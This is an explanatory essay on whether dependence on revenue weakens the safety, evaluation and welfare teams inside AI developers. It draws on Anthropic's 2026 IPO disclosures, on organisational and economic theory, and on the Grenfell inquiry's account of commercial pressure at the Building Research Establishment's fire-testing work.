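# Does dependence on revenue weaken safety, evaluation and welfare teams inside AI developers?

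## What would it mean for a safety team's mandate to erode?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell the use of them. Most of their employees build, run or sell the models, while a smaller number work on safety, evaluation or model welfare, which no customer has ordered. A safety team researches or builds ways to keep models from causing harm. An evaluation team tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and reports whether they are fit for release. A welfare team studies whether models have interests that people could harm, and what should be done if they do.

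Critics of the industry expect a company that depends on revenue to gradually weaken its safety, evaluation and welfare teams. Developers tend to answer that revenue pays for those teams. Both claims can be true, since a team can grow every year and still lose the power to stop anything.

The question is older than AI. Many organisations have a non-commercial mandate, a duty they perform although no customer pays for it directly, and some of them have had to start earning revenue. Governments have turned some public offices into self-financing bodies, which cover their costs from fees, sales or borrowing instead of money from a legislature. Drug regulators, among others, collect user fees, which are charges on the firms and people that use a public body or fall under its rules. The usual worry about all of these organisations is mission drift, in which an organisation's actual work gradually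 moves away from its stated purpose.

A team's mandate is its assigned job and the money, access and authority it has to do that job. The mandate erodes when the team can do less of the job than before, even though the job still needs to be done.

### Why these teams count as costs

Firms commonly divide themselves into profit centres, whose managers answer for both income and spending, and cost centres, whose managers answer only for spending. Developers don't bill customers for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so the team that runs the tests has no income to set against its salaries and computing bills. American accounting rules also require companies to deduct most research spending from income in the period when they spend the money. A 2026 study that averts a disaster in 2030 therefore slightly lowers reported income for 2026, and the accounts never record the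 loss it prevented.

Outsiders can see very little of this spending. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reading of a draft, reports that Anthropic gave no figure for its safety research and called the returns on its safety investments unclear. The article also reports that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

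None of this makes a cut inevitable, since companies keep lawyers and payroll clerks, who are costs too. Some safety work also helps sell products. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. That is plausible for a coding assistant, because clients don't want it to delete their databases. It is harder to identify customers who would pay extra for welfare research, such as a study of whether the assistant minds its work.

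### Where the money comes from

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, the small unit of text that models process and generate, and it also sells subscriptions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). OpenAI has added advertisements for ChatGPT's free users and for subscribers on its cheapest plan, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

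Investors supply money in exchange for shares, or lend it on terms that let them take shares later. A parent company can pay a laboratory's bills out of another business, as Alphabet can with Google's advertising income. Cloud companies rent out computing power, which is the largest expense, and often own part of the developer that rents it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to put in up to $20 billion more, Daily Sabah reports, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised larger sums to both companies: at least $110 billion to Amazon and, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. When Anthropic sells more, a supplier that is also a shareholder gains both from renting out computing power and from its shares.

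Developers often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is much higher than the revenue it books in a year. Anthropic disclosed a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. It booked $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year.

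Anthropic's spending commitments are larger still, at $900.9 billion according to NDTV Profit, with about $451.6 billion of that falling before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the money is for computing. The Indian Express reports that roughly 80% of the smaller total in the draft prospectus either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. But many of Anthropic's largest customers can cut their spending fairly easily, and two customers brought in nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

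Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It priced its shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its run rate from press reports and executives' remarks instead of a public prospectus. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), a blog that cites the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to roughly $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it had hoped for, and deferred its own listing to 2027. The listing date, at least, is consistent with a Reuters story in Prothom Alo, *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, which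 says OpenAI is expected to seek a listing as early as next year.

### Customers' money and investors' expectations

Revenue dependence is the degree to which an organisation relies on income from customers to survive and grow. People often confuse it with dependence on investors who expect revenue later, and Anthropic's accounts show why the two should be separated. Each period's revenue plus its operating loss equals its operating costs, so dividing revenue by that sum gives the share of costs that customers covered.

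| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $1.26 billion | 96% |

In 2024 Anthropic was funded mostly by investors who expected it to win customers, and it depended only slightly on actual revenue. By 2026, less than two years later, it depended on revenue almost completely. Anyone who claims that revenue eroded a team's mandate in 2024 therefore has to mean expected revenue.

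The two kinds of dependence also create pressure at different times. A developer that holds back a model for another month of tests loses a month of sales and notices at once. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, The Indian Express reports. Investors can wait longer, and a few may prefer caution, but they respond to guesses about growth. Some current and prospective shareholders lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

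A shortage of cash is a poor explanation for anything that happens to a safety team at Anthropic now. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this is most of the $141 billion it had ever raised. Salaries for several hundred safety researchers would be a tiny fraction of that sum. But the researchers also need computing power, and product teams want the same chips. So any pressure on a safety team has to come from the company's long commitments, the competition for computing power and the growth that investors expect.

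The new shareholders also cannot force the company to change course on their own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance profit against a stated public benefit, a trust of financially disinterested people elects most of the board, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But public shareholders can sell. If enough of them do, the share price falls, which makes the next fundraising more expensive and pay in shares less attractive to recruits.

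In February 2026, Amodei admitted to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible" (quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing in November, he promised in writing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" and said the money strengthened its resolve. Neither statement shows whether any team lost anything, which can only be learned by looking at the team itself.

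### Five things a team can lose

The most visible part of a mandate is its written remit: the charter, the job descriptions, and the duties assigned by the developer's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Rijo notes a new warning in the company's amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet the policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Signs of erosion include a duty that disappears between two versions of a document, or a "must" that becomes a "should consider". But a careful team would also delete a test that every model now passes, because the result is no longer informative. Whether a deletion counts as erosion depends on whether another test replaced the old one or another team took over the duty.

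A safety team's resources are its staff, computing power and time. Signs that they are eroding are vacancies that stay open, experiments that wait while product work runs, and a testing period that shrinks from weeks to days. Automation can produce similar signs even when the team's mandate is intact. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If evaluators get similar help, a smaller team could run more tests in less time. The number and depth of finished tests would therefore be better evidence than the number of staff. Some organisations guard against unannounced transfers by ring-fencing resources, which means reserving money, computing power or staff for one purpose so that managers cannot move them to another.

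A team may keep its staff and budget but lose access to models and data. For example, evaluators might receive a model only two days before launch, test an earlier version than the one customers will get, or lose access to its training records. A company would also have good reason to tighten access after a break-in, but then the engineers who build the model should lose some access too, so security is a weak explanation if only the evaluators are restricted.

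The most important part of a safety team's mandate is probably its authority over whether a model is released, delayed, restricted or withheld. A team has lost authority if it could once block a launch and now only advises, or if managers set the launch date before the tests finish. If the company moves the decision up to a board committee, the team loses its sign-off, but its findings go to people with more power, which could easily be an improvement.

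The hardest case to judge is a merger, in which a developer dissolves a separate safety team and moves its members into the engineering groups whose work they used to review. There is a good argument for doing this, because people who sit with the engineers catch faults while they are easy to fix, whereas a separate team finds them the week before launch. But the reviewers' pay and promotion may now depend on a manager whose launch date their review threatens. Nobody can tell from an organisation chart whether a merger is useful or harmful. It would help to know who writes the reviewers' appraisals, whether they can take a finding past their own manager, and whether anybody still has the power to block a launch.

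A safety team's mandate can also erode if its members lose the freedom to publish or dissent. Signs of this include papers that never clear internal review, especially if flattering ones do, and exit agreements that forbid criticism. However, a developer may hold back a paper because it amounts to instructions for an attack, and a company about to sell shares has to be careful about what its staff say in public because securities law restricts promotion around an offering. Staff may also stay silent without any rule requiring it. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, except its founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most other holders had to wait for up to 180 days. Researchers with savings in the company's shares have a personal reason to hesitate before criticising it, and outsiders will find no record of that hesitation.

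A departure is not itself a change in a safety team's remit, resources, access, authority or freedom to speak, but it is a reason to check for one. Press coverage leans heavily on departures, although they don't show which of the five changed, or whether any did. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist all left in 2026 as the company prepared to go public, but so did its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, and one person familiar with the changes described them as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders.

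### A smaller share, or a smaller amount

Claims about resources most often go wrong by treating a smaller share as a cut. In a fast-growing company, a team's share of the total can fall while the amount it receives rises. Anthropic's computing costs, for example, rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

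Revenue is also a bad yardstick for the size of a safety team. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, while its revenue over the trailing twelve months grew by about 1,200%. A safety team that grew at the same rate as the rest of the staff would have reached 2.7 times its old size, but relative to revenue it would have shrunk by nearly four fifths, as would any other team that grew at that rate.

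Safety's share is better measured against the pool of computing power that safety researchers compete for. The Indian Express reports that, according to Anthropic, safety work took 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Figures from a single week can't show a trend. If the pool doubled over the following year and safety's share fell from 6% to 4%, safety researchers would have a third more computing power than before, even though their share had dropped by a third.

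Which of those two facts matters depends on how much work there is to do. If the job is a fixed set of tests, the amount matters, and the team is better off. If the job grows with the number of models and their capabilities, a larger amount may still fall short. For example, if a hypothetical evaluation team grew from 50 people to 100 while its employer went from two releases a year to eight, it would have half as many people per release. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its growing use of AI in research may advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop and check the matching safety measures. Under those conditions, a safety budget could rise every year, as an amount and even as a share, and still buy less scrutiny of each model.

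## Why would the source of an organisation's money change what it does?

Revenue can weaken a developer's safety team without any customer asking for it. Sociologists and economists have described several ways an organisation's income can change its behaviour without anyone giving an order. The change can come from outside suppliers of money, managers with bonuses, owners who keep what they save, or newly hired staff. A remedy for one of these may not affect the others.

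### Suppliers of money gain influence

Resource dependence theory starts from the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 definition of power, in which B has power over A to the extent that A depends on B. A is more dependent the more it wants something B can provide and the harder that thing is to get elsewhere. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik applied this idea to organisations and argued that whoever controls what an organisation needs will tend to influence it.

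Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, breaks dependence into three parts: how much the organisation needs the resource, how freely the supplier can withhold it, and how few alternatives there are. Every organisation needs electricity, for example, but power companies have little power over their customers' policies because they can't simply refuse to sell it. A small expense can also matter more than a large one if the organisation would stop working without what it pays for.

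By this test, cloud companies probably have more power over Anthropic than almost any customer does. Anthropic can't operate without computing power, and few firms can supply enough. Most customers can leave when they like, but Anthropic would survive the loss of nearly any one of them. The two that brought in almost a quarter of its 2025 revenue are an exception. Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic, because they own shares in it and expect its promised payments. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) describes a similar mutual dependence between Fisher Body, which sold most of its output to General Motors, and General Motors, which couldn't easily buy car bodies in volume from anyone else.

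If the theory is right, a dollar from one of ten thousand small customers should buy less influence than a dollar from one of two large customers. But the theory is mainly about identifiable organisations that make demands. Ten thousand customers who make no demands but switch to a rival that releases sooner could put just as much pressure on a developer.

Outside influences affect a company's decisions partly by changing which departments have power. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) quotes Pfeffer and Salancik's hypothesis that the units "most able to cope with the organization's critical problems" gain power. For instance, the legal department becomes more powerful when the law changes a great deal. If the critical problem is income, the people who bring it in gain more say over budgets and top jobs. They can also influence what information the company collects, and they have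 little reason to seek any that would make another department more important.

By the same reasoning, dependence on outsiders can strengthen a safety team. If a regulator could block a launch, or a bank refused to buy a model without seeing test results, the evaluators could solve a problem that the sales staff couldn't. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) argue in *More than a Metaphor* that most researchers have neglected the theory's most distinctive insight, which is that an organisation depends on several others with conflicting interests and can't satisfy them all. Dependence on customers should therefore do less damage if a developer also depends on researchers or regulators who want more caution.

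Organisations can resist outside demands too. Nienhüser lists several tactics from the book, including creating the illusion that a demand has been met, suppressing information, and trying to set the criteria by which others judge success. A developer could use all of these on a regulator that wants more testing, so outside pressure for safety may produce documents but no tests.

Reviewers disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Nienhüser considers it well confirmed, but the meta-analysis *Resource Dependence Theory* notes that results have not always been consistent. Davis and Cobb object that the original studies of mergers and boards compared whole industries, and patterns across industries need not hold for individual firms. For example, the book reported that companies shared directors with competitors more often in some industries than in others, although American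 law has forbidden true competitors to share directors since 1914. Wry and colleagues examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority cited it only ceremonially. They still describe its hypotheses about mergers, alliances, boards and the replacement of executives as largely supported. Most of this research is about relations between organisations, so it supports claims about a safety team inside one only indirectly.

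### Measured work displaces unmeasured work

Even a company that no outsider controls may neglect safety if it rewards its managers for something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who has several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a teacher who receives a bonus for students' test scores. The teacher works harder on the basic skills that the tests cover, but spends less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests miss. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

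In the model, the employee receives a fixed salary plus a bonus for measured results. Suppose that the employer can measure task 1 (basic skills) but not task 2 (higher-order thinking). If the employee does some of both, the best bonus rate for task 1 is:

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly effort on each task becomes tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes the other harder. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the employee drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus when the employee is more averse to risk (r) or the measurement is noisier (σ²).

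If a bonus displaces work worth as much as the gain, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the job. When the contractor can move time freely between tasks, any bonus for finishing on schedule makes him abandon all the unmeasured work. A fixed fee is better, even if he doesn't mind risk.

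The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and are happy to divide it however the employer prefers. That may be optimistic for AI researchers, since an engineer on a fixed salary may still enjoy building a new product more than checking an old one.

A developer can measure sales, users and launch dates, but not how many accidents it has prevented. If managers' bonuses or promotions depend on what it can measure, the model predicts that they will neglect the work it can't. Shares in the company have a more mixed effect, because an accident would also reduce their value. The effect of rewards also depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. C₁₂ in the formula can be negative, which means that doing one task makes the other easier. An engineer who fixes an AI model's errors for customers may learn where it behaves dangerously, in which case rewarding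 product work would also help safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. This is an argument for keeping safety staff in a separate team on fixed pay rather than moving them into product groups whose managers are responsible for launch dates. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage an unmeasured task by limiting or weakening the rewards for competing tasks.

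Real firms seem to withhold bonuses in some of the situations where the model predicts they would. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, whose franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit reward for sales or profit. They think the chains want the salaried managers to look after the restaurant's long-term value. The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that this is the chains' reason.

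Separating safety jobs from commercial ones lets each team concentrate on its own work, but someone above both teams still has to divide the computing power between them. If that person's bonus depends on sales, they still have an incentive to favour commercial work.

### An illustration: dividing 100 units of computing power

Suppose that a manager has 100 units of computing power. She gives x units to product work and 100 − x to safety work, and she wants to maximise

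w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about product work. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the hundredth unit given to a team is less useful than the first.

At the best split, moving one more unit in either direction would gain nothing. This means that w/(2√x) must equal (1 − w)/(2√(100 − x)). Rearranging and squaring gives (100 − x)/x = (1 − w)²/w², and so

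safety's share = (1 − w)² ÷ (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Weight on product work (w) | Safety's share | Safety's units out of 100 | Safety's units out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50 | 500 |
| 0.7 | about 16% | about 16 | about 155 |
| 0.9 | about 1% | about 1 | about 12 |

A fairly small change in priorities causes a large change in the split. At w = 0.7, the manager still gives safety 30% of the weight but only about 16% of the computing power.

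If the budget grows tenfold while w rises from 0.5 to 0.7, safety's share falls from 50% to about 16%, but its computing power rises from 50 units to about 155. If w rises above about 0.81, however, the safety team ends up with fewer units than it started with, despite the larger budget.

The exact numbers depend on the use of square roots. With logarithms, returns would diminish faster and safety's share would equal 1 − w, which is 30% at w = 0.7 and 10% at w = 0.9. The share would still fall as w rose. The illustration also doesn't explain why w would rise. Powerful customers, a bonus scheme or a new manager could all raise it.

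### Savings whose costs fall on others

Owners may also cut safety work because they keep the savings while other people suffer the harm. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a contractor. A contract can't cover every situation, so the contractor may find a way to hire fewer or cheaper guards without breaking it.

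In their model, a prison manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after its costs. The socially best level of cost-cutting is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, meaning that the savings from a little more effort, minus the damage to quality, equal the cost of that effort. A private contractor goes further, until c′(e) = 1, because he doesn't need the government's permission to cut costs and doesn't bear the damage to quality.

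The contractor also does too little to improve quality, because he has to negotiate a higher price for any improvement and, in the model, gets half of its value. A government employee needs approval to cut costs or improve quality and may be replaceable, so he has weaker reasons to do the first and no stronger reasons to do the second. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is the safer choice when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and quality improvements matter little, or when public employees have good enough incentives to improve quality.

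A developer that shortens its tests is in a similar position to the contractor, because much of the added risk falls on people who have no contract with it. Hart and colleagues' model may even understate the problem here, because they assume that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves, although they admit that failing to train prison guards might. Skipping a test for dangerous abilities could easily save a few million dollars and do far more damage than that.

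But this theory is about who owns and controls an organisation, and it applies whether the money comes from investors or customers. A developer with no sales would also keep any savings from cutting back on testing. The theory is more informative about public bodies that have to start funding themselves. Their managers start to behave more like contractors if they can make cuts without permission and keep the savings.

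### How a mission drifts

The economic models describe a single decision, whereas mission drift builds up over many. The economist Burton Weisbrod argued in *The Pitfalls of Profits* (2004) that non-profits should get out of commercial ventures, which they often start to pay for their charitable work. Suppose a museum opens a shop to pay its conservators. A bad year at the shop threatens the conservators' jobs, so the director spends more time on the shop and begins to choose exhibitions partly for what they will sell. Each choice is defensible, and the director may make all of them to protect conservation.

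Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, in *The governance of social enterprises* (2014), distinguish businesses that sell to the people they exist to help from businesses that sell to one group in order to help another. A lender to poor households is the first kind, and its borrowers can at least refuse a bad loan. When someone else pays, the people the business is meant to help have no purchases to withhold. AI safety work mostly resembles the second kind, because companies buy the models while the public receives much of the protection.

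Grimes, Williams and Zhao object in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019) to treating drift only as a slide from social aims towards profit. Organisations can drift in other directions, and a change of course can be a sensible adaptation. This caution is useful for AI developers because building and selling AI is usually part of their stated purpose, so a growing product division is not in itself drift. It is evidence of drift if the company promised to put some other duty first and has stopped doing so.

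An organisation can drift even if nobody in it changes their mind, because new people replace those who leave. According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik thought outside control enters an organisation mainly through the choice of executives. People with power prefer candidates who will preserve it, and they tend to pick people with backgrounds like their own, so marketing specialists choose other marketing specialists. If a developer's most powerful managers come from sales, their successors probably will too.

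Hiring can work much faster than this in a growing company. Anthropic grew so fast in the year to September 2026 that at most 37% of its staff at the end of that year had been there at the beginning. The newcomers chose a rich and famous company, while many of the early staff chose a risky one with a cause, so the two groups probably differ in some ways, though the newcomers may care about safety just as much.

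Promotion adds to the effect if managers reward successful launches more readily than well-argued delays. Resignations can also add to it. For example, suppose half of a company's managers care most about safety and half about products. If 20% of the safety-minded managers and 10% of the others leave each year, and their replacements have the same mix of priorities as those who stayed, the safety-minded share falls from 50% to about 36% in five years.

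Selection can also have the opposite effect, because a developer known for caution may attract researchers who would refuse to work for its rivals. Its managers then have a reason to listen to those researchers, since they risk losing them. Nienhüser also describes Pfeffer and Salancik's view that managers partly serve as scapegoats, so a company can dismiss one to reassure outsiders while changing little else.

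### When earned income protects unpaid work

Money from sources other than customers can also make an organisation dependent. A public laboratory that gets its whole budget from a legislature relies on a single funder that can cut the budget and would be hard to replace. By Emerson's definition, the laboratory is about as dependent as an organisation can be. Pfeffer and Salancik's case studies, on Israeli managers and American defence contractors, were about control by governments. Selling to thousands of customers could make a public laboratory freer, because no single customer could threaten it.

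*Hybrid organisations* (Kay, 2018) describes how political control affected Britain's nationalised industries after the Second World War. Their founders wanted public-spirited boards, but ministers and civil servants interfered, and employees and customers made impossible demands. People who might have served well on those boards went elsewhere. Hart and colleagues add that politicians may use public bodies to reward supporters with jobs, which can produce more staff, and even higher quality, than the public would choose to pay for.

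An organisation that earns money can save some of it. Kay argues that any organisation with varied income and spending needs reserves so that it can plan beyond the current year, and some British public bodies can set their own charges and keep limited reserves. A safety team benefits from the same stability, because it can begin a three-year study only if someone can promise to fund the third year. Sales can also pay for work that no donor or legislature wants to support, which is why non-profits open shops.

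Competition can even make safety a source of income. Hart and colleagues show that a private supplier has exactly the right incentives if buyers can judge quality for themselves and have many suppliers to choose from. Any cut that lowers quality then also lowers the price, so the supplier bears the loss. They consider these conditions a good assumption for most goods, plausible for schools and probably wrong for health care.

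AI models seem closer to health care. A business can notice that a coding assistant keeps deleting files, but it can't easily tell whether the developer checked if the model would help with biological weapons, and others would bear most of the harm if the developer hadn't. Amodei's argument that businesses want controllable models may therefore apply to only some safety work. How much customers pay for safety is an empirical question, as is the size of any bias that fees produce.

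Kay also observes that these mixed organisations can fail commercially or in their public purpose. Commercial failure is hard to miss, because the money runs out and creditors or the government step in, but an organisation can fail in its public purpose for years while its accounts look excellent.

### What each theory predicts

The theories predict different patterns inside an AI developer, and each would be in trouble if a different thing happened.

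| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource dependence | Teams lose authority where a few vital customers or suppliers want speed, and gain it where regulators or large clients demand tests | Teams fare the same whoever supplies the money and whatever those suppliers want |
| Multitask model | Safety work suffers most where managers' pay depends on sales or launch dates, or where the same staff do both jobs | Changing bonuses or separating the jobs has no effect on the tests that staff finish |
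| Non-contractible quality | Developers cut the checks that outsiders can't see and keep the ones that customers can judge | Visible and invisible checks shrink together |
| Mission drift | Practice changes slowly as staff and managers turn over, often while the written remit stays the same | Teams lose powers suddenly under the same leaders |
| Earned income as protection | Unpaid work becomes larger and steadier as the customer base grows and broadens | Revenue grows and broadens, but unpaid work shrinks or loses its independence |

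The most useful case for comparing the theories would be a developer that goes from a few large customers to thousands of small ones. Resource dependence and the theory of earned income both predict that its safety team would become freer. The multitask model predicts no improvement if managers' bonuses still depend on sales.

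## What happened when a public testing laboratory had to live on its customers?

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) began as a British government agency and became one of the world's leading authorities on how buildings burn. In 1997 the government privatised it. BRE then depended on contracts for its income, both with its former department and with the manufacturers whose products it tested.

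On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry investigated how builders had come to wrap the tower in combustible material. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), one volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, contains its account of BRE. Much of the volume is about two brands of foam insulation: Celotex RS5000, which made up most of the insulation on the tower, and Kingspan K15, which made up about 5%. The flames spread so quickly mainly because of a different product, Arconic's aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. So BRE's dealings with the insulation makers can't explain the whole fire, but they are unusually well documented, partly because a BRE technician wore a head-mounted camera.

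BRE sold fire tests to manufacturers, and it also had information about dangerous materials that the government needed. It earned nothing from warnings to the government unless a contract required them, so they were the part of its work closest to a non-commercial mandate.

### Who paid for a test, and who built the wall

Official guidance was that insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall should be of "limited combustibility", a standard that K15 and RS5000 could not meet. A manufacturer could still have its foam used on these buildings if the complete wall passed a large-scale fire test called BS 8414. BRE developed the test, published the pass criteria (BR 135), and for many years was the only organisation in the country that could carry out the test.

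The test uses a rig that reproduces an external wall, with its frame or masonry, insulation, fire barriers and outer panels. Among other things, the wall fails if sensors high on the rig get hotter than 600°C or if flames go over the top too early. A pass covers only the exact combination of materials tested, so it no longer applies if a builder uses different outer panels.

The manufacturer, known as the sponsor, paid for the test and chose what went on the rig. BRE said in all its test reports that the design was entirely up to the sponsor. Celotex, for example, hired an outside company, Simco, to design and assemble its rig, and had the materials delivered to BRE's burn hall. BRE asked for drawings but hadn't trained the burn hall staff to understand them. It also had forms for checking the components, but the staff didn't normally use them.

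Sponsors stood to gain a lot from a good result. Celotex calculated that it had missed the chance to sell 70,000 square metres of insulation in about six months because it had nothing to offer for tall buildings. It asked Jonathan Roper, who had joined straight from a business degree, to fix this, and tied 20% of his potential bonus to success. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about this kind of reward, although the inquiry didn't think the bonus was his main motive.

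BRE could lose business even though no other laboratory in the country ran this test, because a manufacturer could manage without the test. That weakened the strong position BRE should have had by Emerson's definition of power. Kingspan sponsored none of these tests between June 2008 and January 2014. For much of that time it relied on a certificate that wrongly said K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility. The certificate came from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), a membership body for councils' building inspectors, to which Kingspan had given no fire test data. Kingspan went back to BRE only after a consultancy and a large private inspection body had pressed it for evidence.

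### What BRE told Kingspan, and what it wrote down

Kingspan's first large-scale test, in May 2005, used a non-combustible outer board that nobody would have fitted to a real building. The wall met the criteria. Two Kingspan employees told the inquiry that BRE had advised them on the components and had suggested that a pass could support a report covering other non-combustible panels. Dr Sarah Colwell of BRE denied giving this advice, but the inquiry found her evidence unconvincing. BRE never wrote the wider report, and in 2006 it complained about a Kingspan flyer which claimed that K15 itself had been certified. Kingspan withdrew the flyer.

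Kingspan then changed the foam's chemistry and put small perforations in its foil covering. In December 2007, it sponsored a test of a wall containing the new version. Ivor Meredith, who managed Kingspan's testing, described the result as a "raging inferno". BRE stopped the test early because the laboratory might have caught fire. Meredith suspected that the perforations helped the foam to ignite, and the findings of Professor Luke Bisby, an expert witness to the inquiry, tend to support him.

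Meredith reported to his managers that BRE's "official line" was that the system as a whole had failed and that nobody could blame any single component. He also reported that BRE staff had said unofficially that the insulation had been fully involved in the fire, that its core had kept burning after the flame source was out, and that they didn't remember K15 behaving like that in 2005. Two days after sending the report, Meredith emailed Colwell asking her to confirm that BRE would not depart from the official statement.

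BRE's witnesses denied making such comments. The inquiry believed Meredith, who had reported them at the time and had no obvious reason to invent them. The official line was technically correct, because BS 8414 tests a whole wall, but it was also convenient. Kingspan's managers used the same argument to explain why they took no action, even after three more walls containing the new foam failed in 2008. They kept selling the new K15 on the basis of the 2005 test of the old one.

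Kingspan returned in 2014, and in March a wall containing a modified version of K15 failed its test. The inquiry saw a recording of Philip Clark, who ran the burn hall, advising Meredith during the test on how to argue about what the results showed. Kingspan disputed the results, first making a formal complaint and then warning that it was consulting lawyers. BRE studied its video of the fire and refused to classify the wall.

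In July 2014 Kingspan finally passed, again with a trial version of its K15 foam that it never sold. There was evidence that Meredith had arranged for the "trial" labels to be removed before the boards reached BRE, whose reports simply called the product K15. BRE seems to have been deceived, though this would have been harder if it had taken more care to identify what it was testing.

### The boards that the Celotex report left out

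Celotex's first test, on 14 February 2014, ended after 26 minutes when flames went over the top of the rig. Clark's head camera recorded him saying that he had "seen worse" and that "for a first attempt it's not bad, actually" before he turned it off. Roper said that Clark then discussed how to stop the outer panels cracking. Clark denied it, but the inquiry accepted Roper's account.

Celotex made two important changes before it tried again. It replaced most of the 8 mm outer panels with 12 mm ones, and it put 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, by the upper heat sensors and at the top of the rig. To keep the surface nearly level, it covered these boards with ruby red 8 mm panels. It didn't commission new drawings.

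The test wall passed on 2 May 2014. BRE's report left out the magnesium oxide boards and the thinner red panels, so readers would have thought that an ordinary wall with Celotex foam had met the criteria. Celotex sold the foam as RS5000 and kept quiet about the boards.

Clark said he had never known about them. The inquiry concluded that he had, and the evidence is fairly strong. He signed for panels of two thicknesses, and during the test he talked about "changing two things at the same time". The man who assembled the rig said nobody had told him to hide anything, and the rig then stood in BRE's hall for 17 days with a red band across it. Roper also asked Clark to have that part of the wall photographed as it came down, which he is unlikely to have done if he was trying to deceive Clark.

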